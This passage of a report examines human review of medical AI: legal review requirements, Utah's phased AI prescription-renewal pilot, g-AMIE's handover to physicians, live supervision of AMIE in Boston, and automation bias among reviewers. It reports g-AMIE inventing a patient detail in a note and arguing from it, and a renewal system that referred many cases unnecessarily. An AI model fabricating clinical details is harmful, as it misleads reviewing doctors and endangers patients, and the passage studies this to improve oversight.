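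| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention if the person asks, where the law allows such a decision by contract or consent |
| AI Act Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Illinois therapy law | A therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan written by AI | Review and approval by a licensed professional |
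| California Senate Bill 1120 | An insurer's denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | A decision by a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional |

OpenAI has narrowed its rule on advice. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the October 2025 version, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. The current version applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own headache doesn't break the rule, and no professional has to see the answer. OpenAI also doesn't define "appropriate involvement" by a professional, so a clinic could read it as a doctor checking every answer or as a doctor approving the tool once.

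When the 2025 wording appeared, Baker Donelson, a law firm, noted that OpenAI's tools would keep answering legal and medical questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users. That criticism is fair for someone using ChatGPT alone, who becomes responsible for the decision but has no professional to review it. A clinic that builds its own tool can more easily arrange that review.

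Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one for the activity. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. An earlier version, described in Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, applied these requirements only to consumer-facing outputs. The current version also covers decisions about a person, such as ranking a tenant's application.

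The policy exempts general information, explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, and fixed rules that the model applies without judging the individual. Liu and colleagues' flowchart system would probably not qualify for the last exemption and would need review, because a language model picks the chart. The policy has no exception for emergencies, so following it literally would also delay the advice to call an ambulance.

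Anthropic doesn't require human review of favorable recommendations, such as paying an insurance claim in full or approving care that a clinician has ordered. California's insurance law similarly lets insurers automate approvals but reserves denials to clinicians. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong refusal usually hurts the patient more than a wrong approval, but wrongly approving a prescription can put someone in hospital.

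Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Borderline cases depend on the meaning of "solely". In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the article might still apply to an insurer whose clerk clicks "approve" on whatever the software recommends. It probably doesn't apply to a chatbot's advice to rest, because the user still decides what to do.

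Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. For most of these systems, it doesn't require anyone to check each decision. The high-risk list includes emergency patient triage, but answering questions about headaches doesn't put a general chatbot on the list. Under a delay that became law in July 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

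Illinois bars AI from therapeutic conversation with clients, even if a professional reviews it. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots instead limits what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to the state AI office's FAQ. The same conversation between a distressed user and a mental health chatbot could therefore be legal in Utah but illegal in Illinois.

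### How Utah's pilot releases control in stages

Utah is setting aside a review requirement step by step in a pilot of AI prescription renewals. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah and Doctronic signed the pilot agreement in October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026. Doctronic is protected from the state's unprofessional conduct laws as long as it follows the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*.

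The system may only renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 drugs. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle.
2. The system checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
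3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue blood tests.
4. The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The agreement then reduces the physicians' control in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The physician would judge whether the renewal was appropriate, the history was accurate, and the system had properly checked for drug interactions and symptoms. For the next 1,000 patients, the system could send renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians would review every one afterwards. After that, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

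Utah has since changed the first step to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines, and the state's AI office must still approve the move to the second phase. This is a clear improvement, because correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the AI will handle antidepressants correctly. The office also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

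If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The monthly samples are even weaker at catching rare mistakes. Suppose Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them were dangerous. A random 10% sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample would miss them about 60% of the time. Reviewers would also see any dangerous renewals only after the patients had received the drugs.

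Some requests go to a doctor in every phase. Doctronic's system must refer cases with conflicting information, unusual complexity or signs that a drug may be causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI. The system may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. If the system refuses a renewal, the patient can get a code for a free video visit with a doctor, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

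The state has set firmer conditions for later pilots. The Legion Health pilot has hard stops for suicidality, signs of mania and pregnancy. It also requires that physicians and the AI agree in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce. The Doctronic agreement uses the same kind of benchmark but gives no figure for it. In the care pathway pilots, which include Nolla's, two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and a severe adverse event sends every case back to human review. Without that last condition, a system could continue to operate with less review after its performance no longer justified it.

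Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the programme.

### What the first months showed

Seven months after launch, Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot in Utah was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A physician checked every renewal in that phase, so the results so far don't show how the AI performs without review. Some news coverage gave the impression that the AI was already working without review. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, for instance, reported that Utah had let an AI system renew prescriptions without human oversight.

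In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended it. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend renewing 720, the first physician would question about 65 of those, and neither physician would support about 22.

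The 97% agreement rate is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could only raise the rate. Nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved, some of which may have been mistakes. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent evaluation.

At launch, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Doctronic's proposal contains a similar figure, 99.2%, from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that compared the AI's treatment plans with the clinicians'. If the claim came from that study, it was about urgent-care treatment plans rather than prescription renewals. In actual renewals, the first physician agreed with the AI 91% of the time.

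That lower rate may not be bad. In a presentation to the medical board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, Legion's 98% requirement may be higher than the rate at which two doctors agree, and a pilot that meets it may have unusually easy cases or reviewers who go along with the AI.

The system also erred towards caution. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of the clinical referrals unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would probably let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned. It would also make the earlier reviews weaker evidence, since they tested a more cautious system.

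According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months in. By Doctronic's own analysis, the disagreements reported by then carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

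### Should review be compulsory?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that when a patient seeking a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician works out whether the drug is the cause.

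The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the board's immediate worry but not its main one about what happens once the reviews stop. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

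One argument against compulsory review is that some people have no doctor to do it. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Someone who can't get an appointment may stop taking a drug that prevents strokes. Review also costs money. At an assumed three minutes each, checking the 720 recommended renewals in the example above would take a doctor 36 hours and find about 22 that neither physician supported, or about one every hour and 40 minutes. That is worth paying for if the mistakes are dangerous, but not if most are as minor as those reported so far.

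The board's argument is also weaker if doctors renew many prescriptions without assessing the patient, as Doctronic claims. The chatbot asks about side effects every time. But Doctronic benefits from a favourable comparison, and a doctor who renews quickly may already know the patient. The pilot would be more informative if reviewers also checked a sample of doctors' renewals, without knowing which renewals came from the AI.

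Accountability is the other common argument for review, but a company can provide it without anyone checking each case. In Utah, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry insurance or cover the risk itself. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides independently in later phases. Patients will then have someone to hold responsible after an error, but that physician may never have seen the case, and only a review can stop the wrong drug from reaching the patient. The agreement even protects such physicians from state discipline for relying on the AI, provided they do nothing beyond being the named prescriber.

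Review is easiest to justify when mistakes are serious and the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as the patient's history or how they looked last month. When mistakes are minor and the reviewer has only the AI's transcript, checking a sample is probably enough. Data could settle much of the argument about delay, but the Doctronic agreement lists the time from request to pharmacy only among the measures for the third phase. Unless Utah also records it in the first phase, nobody will know how much time patients saved when the doctors stopped checking.

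## Passing the case to a professional and reviewing it

A doctor who reviews a case without meeting the patient can only work with what the AI system passes on. Suppose the woman with the new headache mentions in her chat that she recently started a contraceptive pill. If the summary leaves this out, even a careful doctor could approve the wrong plan.

### What the doctor needs

Whoever takes over a case needs a summary, the evidence behind it, a list of what nobody knows yet, the urgency and the decision they have to make. For the woman with the headache, an invented handover might look like this:

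| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary | Woman, 34. New headaches for three weeks, about twice a week. Started a combined contraceptive pill two months ago. |
| Evidence | Her third message: "It's always on one side, and light makes it worse." |
| Unknown | Her blood pressure. Whether she sees zigzag lines or flashing lights before the pain starts. Nobody has examined her. |
| Urgency | A doctor should decide today. |
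| Decision wanted | Should she stop taking the pill, and how soon does she need an appointment? |

The third row matters most here. Migraine with visual disturbances raises the risk of stroke in women who take this kind of pill, so the doctor's decision depends on a question the chatbot never asked. Without that row, the summary would still read well and the doctor might not notice the gap. The last row also matters, because a doctor who is simply asked to "please review" may improve the advice about painkillers without considering the pill.

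A confidence score can't replace the list of unknowns. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal reasoning in the Boston trial and found that its confidence rose as a chat went on, but that higher confidence didn't mean a more accurate diagnosis. They concluded that showing the model's reasoning to doctors would probably not improve the doctors' diagnoses.

### SOAP notes and I-PASS

Doctors already have standard formats for written notes. The best known is the SOAP note, which the American physician Lawrence Weed devised, and its name comes from its four parts:

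- Subjective: what the patient reports, including symptoms, history, medicines and allergies.
- Objective: what somebody has measured or observed, such as blood pressure, examination findings and test results.
- Assessment: the likely diagnosis and the alternatives.
- Plan: tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up.

A SOAP note separates what the patient reported from what the writer concluded, so a reviewer can accept the first and question the second. But a chatbot can't examine anyone, so it often has little to put under Objective. If that part is blank, the doctor can't tell whether the woman's blood pressure was normal or nobody measured it, so the chatbot should write "not measured". The format also has no separate place for the urgency of the case or the question the doctor must answer.

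Hospitals have worked on a similar problem at shift changes, when one doctor passes patients to another. In the I-PASS handover method, the outgoing doctor first gives the illness severity, then a patient summary, an action list, and a warning of what might go wrong and what to do about it. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back, a step called synthesis by receiver.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested the I-PASS handover programme in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, using 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that train paediatricians. After the hospitals introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

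Other improvements may have contributed, because the study compared each hospital with itself before and after the change. The hospitals also trained their doctors and observed them at work, so a chatbot company can't expect the same benefit from just copying the headings. Still, I-PASS covers the urgency and the plan if the patient gets worse, both of which a SOAP note can easily leave out.

The final step is the hardest to copy, because a doctor who reads a note hours after the chat has nobody to repeat it back to. Software could do part of this job by comparing her decision with the note, for example by warning her if she has approved a drug to which the patient reported an allergy.

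### How g-AMIE prepares a case

Google's researchers designed a full handover of this kind for the version of AMIE that leaves medical advice to a physician. They call it g-AMIE, for "guardrailed AMIE". According to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, a case goes through these steps:

1. Intake. g-AMIE asks about the patient's main complaint, other symptoms and medical history. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it knows, then decides whether to keep asking. It moves on once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
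2. Testing the diagnoses. It asks questions that help to tell the possible diagnoses apart and updates its list after each answer. The patient doesn't see the list.
3. Closing. It summarises what the patient reported, asks whether the summary is right and invites questions. It then explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
4. Writing the note. Another agent writes the Subjective and Objective parts first, since these only summarise the chat. It then writes the Assessment and Plan, which require clinical reasoning.
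5. Drafting the message. The same agent drafts a message to the patient with the proposed diagnosis and next steps.
6. Review. A primary care physician reads the case, edits it if necessary, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The third step resembles the last step of I-PASS, except that the patient does the checking. This works well for facts she knows, such as which medicines she takes, but she can't check the diagnosis because g-AMIE hasn't told her what it is.

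A second agent checks every reply for individualised advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts per turn. The researchers added this agent because worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give them one. When an actor in the trial asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and explained that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

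Even people can't always tell what counts as advice. While building the agent, the researchers had three raters label 1,309 turns from older AMIE chats as advice or not, and the raters agreed 80% of the time.

The doctor works in an interface called the clinician cockpit. The researchers designed it with ten outpatient doctors, who preferred the SOAP format and wanted to see the original conversation. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the draft but not the transcript, so she can always compare g-AMIE's account with the patient's own words.

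### The trial with 60 simulated cases

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians who had to follow the same ban on advice. One group had 20 primary care physicians with only a few years of independent practice. The other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but often work under a physician's supervision. For each of 60 scenarios, the same actor played the patient in three text chats, one with g-AMIE and one with a clinician from each group.

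Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who had produced them. Other physicians rated the results, and a language model compared the diagnoses and plans with the correct answers for each scenario.

| Measure (%) | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases without individualised advice | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
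| Danger signs covered in the chat | 64.2 | 40.0 | 51.7 |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5 | 32.9 | 34.1 |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |

In six cases g-AMIE may have given advice, but the rater was not certain about any of them. In one borderline case, it told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. By contrast, one physician said at the end of a chat, without waiting for a reviewer's approval, that she would order blood work because the patient's epilepsy drug needed a new dose.

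The table doesn't fairly rank AI against clinicians. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses while taking a history, but those in the study had to stop doing so, without any training in the new method. They also had to type, whereas most consultations involve speech and an examination. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about how well these professionals do their usual work.

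g-AMIE's own figures are more useful for judging the handover. Each scenario had ten questions about danger signs, and g-AMIE covered about six of them. Good doctors wouldn't ask all ten either, since some stop mattering once the patient has answered others. But the reviewing doctor needs to know which ones g-AMIE didn't ask. She could work this out from the transcript, but it would be quicker if the note included them in a list.

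The notes were usually accurate. The rate of made-up or misremembered details was 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then said there was none and argued that this made an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A doctor who read only the note would find this argument convincing. The researchers found that the reviewing doctors consistently corrected invented details when they edited the notes.

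The reviewing doctors also often added to the note that a patient needed a higher level of care, whoever had written it. The researchers illustrate their interface with a real g-AMIE note that doesn't mention that the patient might need hospital treatment. A separate line for urgency, as in I-PASS, might reduce such omissions, but the trial didn't test one.

### How much time review saves

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The two studies used different doctors, and typed consultations are slow. It is unknown how much time review would save compared with a phone call.

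The figure also excludes the extra time needed when the doctor decides not to send the message. Suppose a full consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12. If the 7% of patients whose message isn't sent also need a full consultation, the average time rises to 13.4 minutes, and the saving falls from 40% to about a third.

g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than those of the clinicians, probably because they were much longer. Many edits simply shortened them. A company could save its reviewers some time by making the system write less, provided that it doesn't cut the unknowns to do so.

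### Did the doctors' review make the cases better?

The doctors accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but independent physicians considered only half of the doctors' decisions on these messages appropriate. In 43.3% of cases they thought the doctor hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. The doctors' decisions on the clinicians' cases were rated appropriate even less often, at 40.0% and 28.3%.

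The edits didn't reliably improve the diagnoses either. Out of 60 cases, they made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in 4, worse in 13 and no different in quality in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that edits make diagnoses worse. Edits to the plan tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up recommendations better.

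*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* offers several explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses were often already good, so they had more room to get worse than better, while the clinicians' weaker diagnoses tended to improve. The reviewing doctors often shortened the note by deleting g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses, though a rater might have wanted to keep them. The doctors had no specific training for the task and didn't know which tests or services would be available to these imaginary patients. They also couldn't write to the patient with a question. For the woman with the headache, asking "Do you see zigzag lines before the pain starts?" would be much quicker than a second consultation.

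These results are a reason not to assume that a doctor's edits always make an AI's work safer. Review may still be useful, because its main purpose is to catch rare dangerous mistakes, and 60 cases are too few to show how often it does. A service could ask its reviewers to concentrate on missed danger signs, urgency and follow-up, and to change the list of diagnoses only when they can give a reason. It should also have other doctors compare a sample of cases before and after editing.

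Drafts probably need more correction when the AI hasn't questioned the patient first. NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a test in which six language models drafted replies to real, anonymised messages from patients, using their medical histories. The models tended to go straight to a diagnosis or treatment where a doctor would have asked when the pain started. They wrote with more empathy than the doctors but made so many errors that some doctors didn't want to use them. A doctor who receives such a draft may still have to contact the patient, in which case the draft saves her little work.

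### Live supervision in Boston

g-AMIE's trial used actors. The study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had real patients, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to them directly. A reviewer who read the chat the next day could not have taken back a frightening or mistaken suggestion, so a physician watched each chat as it happened.

Seven internal medicine physicians shared this work after training in when to intervene. After a pilot with the first ten patients, the hospital paused recruitment until its staff had read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked. They then resumed recruiting without changing the procedure.

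None of the four grounds for stopping a chat arose, but supervisors did correct or add things during the chat or when they talked with the patient afterwards. In their March 2026 version, Brodeur and colleagues counted three occasions when a supervisor added something. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained which changes should make the patient seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

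The count is higher in the version that *The Lancet* published in October, which Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a statement the AI made up) and clinical clarifications in five cases. *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, says the hallucination was a wrong date and that supervisors also stepped in with an explanation when AMIE mentioned cancer as a possibility. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six chats, since the wrong date may have come up in one of the five that needed clarification.

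Supervisors therefore had something to add in 5% or 6% of chats. The wrong date might have done no harm, but a patient who doesn't know when to seek emergency care could wait too long. A company that removed its supervisors because they had never stopped a chat would also lose these corrections.

### Who the 98 patients were

The published analysis covers 98 patients. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat with AMIE, 100 finished it and 98 also had their appointment.

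Of the 14 chats that patients started but didn't finish, seven ended because of technical trouble on the patient's side or departures from the protocol, and five because of system failures. In the other two, the patients turned out to have concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. These concerns didn't match the reasons recorded for their appointments. Staff who screen out such cases will sometimes miss one, so a service's AI also has to recognise them during the chat.

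Several features of the study probably made it safer than ordinary use. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and AMIE didn't have to send any patients to emergency care, so its ability to do this with real patients remains untested. Patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from arguing with AMIE or testing its limits. They needed a laptop or desktop computer for screen sharing and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

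Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether patients got better care than they would have had without the chat. It took place at a single clinic, and the researchers switched to a faster version of the underlying model after 50 chats because replies had become too slow.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google. The physicians who rated AMIE's conversations were also authors. Some had been supervisors too, but none rated a chat they had supervised. In one comparison, they blindly rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the treating doctors, and found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. But the doctors had the patient's records and AMIE's transcript, and could examine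 the patient, so their opinions weren't independent of AMIE's.

Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care. According to Portfolio, it will compare AI-assisted visits with ordinary ones, which the Boston study couldn't do.

### Ways to supervise more chats

Assigning one doctor to each chat is too expensive for everyday use. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a cheaper arrangement used by Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. One doctor can follow several chats this way, but a patient may act on a bad reply before the doctor reaches it. Alan excludes high-risk conversations, which makes this delay easier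 to accept.

ASHABot, which supports community health workers in India, passes a question to people only when it can't answer it. Several nurse-midwives then vote on an answer. A group is less likely to repeat one person's mistake, but each question takes up several people's time. The answers go into the system's knowledge base, so the nurse-midwives shouldn't have to answer the same question again.

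| Arrangement | When a professional checks | What the patient gets before the check | What the professional can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston study | During the chat | Questions and possible diagnoses | Stop the chat, correct errors straight afterwards |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply | The chatbot's replies | Edit a reply, take over the chat |
| g-AMIE | After the chat | Questions only | Edit and send the message, or arrange a follow-up |

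The more an AI system tells patients by itself, the sooner someone needs to check it, so g-AMIE's reviewer can wait longer than Mo's.

### Whether the doctor reads the handover

A handover only helps if the professional reads it in time. In Boston, doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and for 16 of those 60 they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the transcripts. Some doctors also disliked receiving them outside their normal preparation time, because they ended up reviewing the same patient twice.

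When doctors did read the material, most found it useful. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that it helped them prepare for 33 of 44 visits and could have changed their approach in 25. These figures reflect the doctors' own impressions and leave out 38 visits that had no survey. In interviews, doctors compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more discussing what to do.

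Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one doctor considered the preparation somewhat harmful. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and the doctor feared that this had made the patient anxious. Such a list can help a doctor think through unlikely causes, but it can also frighten a patient who has to wait up to five days for an explanation. Under g-AMIE's rules, only the doctor would have seen the list.

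A randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that takes histories before specialist visits at two centres in China, provides better evidence that a handover helps. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes the trial, which included 2,069 participants in its analysis. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, and the specialist received a report before speaking with them. In the control group, the report gave only the patient's age and sex.

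Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA without help from staff, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA. That saves a specialist about two hours over 100 patients. Patients and the people who came with them rated communication as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. These ratings suggest that patients didn't feel rushed, though a shorter visit could still mean that the specialist missed something. PreA's reports included suggested diagnoses and tests as well as the history, so the trial can't show which part saved the time. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful, 56 named the history as one of its most valuable features.

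## How workload and trust in the AI weaken human review

Human review stops adding safety when the reviewer has too many cases to check properly, or when she trusts the AI's answers so much that she no longer checks them. Both lead to quick approvals, and each makes the other worse, because a tired reviewer has more reason to rely on an answer that is usually right. Even a good handover from a chatbot can add to a specialist's workload, because when her consultations get shorter, the hospital can book more patients instead of giving her more time with each.

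*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning (a drop in specificity), which means about 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Time of day isn't the same as workload, so tiredness may not explain the whole drop. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, compared with a typical 50.

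A service's records may not reveal that human review has weakened. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies and ten contain a dangerous mistake. A fresh reviewer might catch nine of the mistakes and an overloaded reviewer only four, but the log will list 1,000 completed reviews in both cases.

### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40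 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (%) | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures don't measure how many mistakes radiologists make in practice. But a more accurate product's rare errors could be harder to catch, since reviewers would see a much longer run of correct answers first. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study in which improving the AI made the human and AI perform worse together.

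Flawed AI advice can also mislead doctors when using a chatbot is optional. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't fully protect them from the flawed advice.

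*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the second group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

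This is promising, partly because the rating doesn't rely on the chatbot's own confidence, which is often a poor guide to its medical errors. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light could also do harm if all three models make the same mistake as the chatbot and the light turns green.

General warnings about AI errors seem to help less while the advice is on the screen. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images by their proportion of dark and light cells, with an AI that gave wrong recommendations for one type of image. Participants who received a warning misclassified 32% of those images, compared with 35% for those who received none and 4% for people working without AI. The warning helped more in a later phase, which tested whether people had adopted the AI's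 mistake. Error rates in that phase were 15% with a warning and 24% without.

Reviewers don't always follow the AI's advice. The research review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and people more confident in their own judgement were less likely to accept incorrect advice. In a trial, general cardiologists who used the language model AMIE for complex cases reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually identified such errors, and their assessments with AMIE had fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists didn't notice.

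### When doctors override the alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses so often that they click past most of the warnings. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital, where doctors overrode about 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs.

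A high override rate can be appropriate. If only five in every 100 alerts matter, a doctor who overrides the other 95 is right to do so. A doctor who ignores all 100 misses every real danger, yet her override rate is only five points higher. Telling the two apart requires checking which alerts they overrode.

Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of overrides of medication alerts appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings but only about 2% for warnings that a patient's kidney function called for a different drug or dose. The hospital could therefore switch off many duplicate-drug warnings with little risk, while the kidney warnings deserved much more attention than they got. Doctors get used to clicking past alerts when many are needless, much as users tire of an assistant that asks permission for every step.

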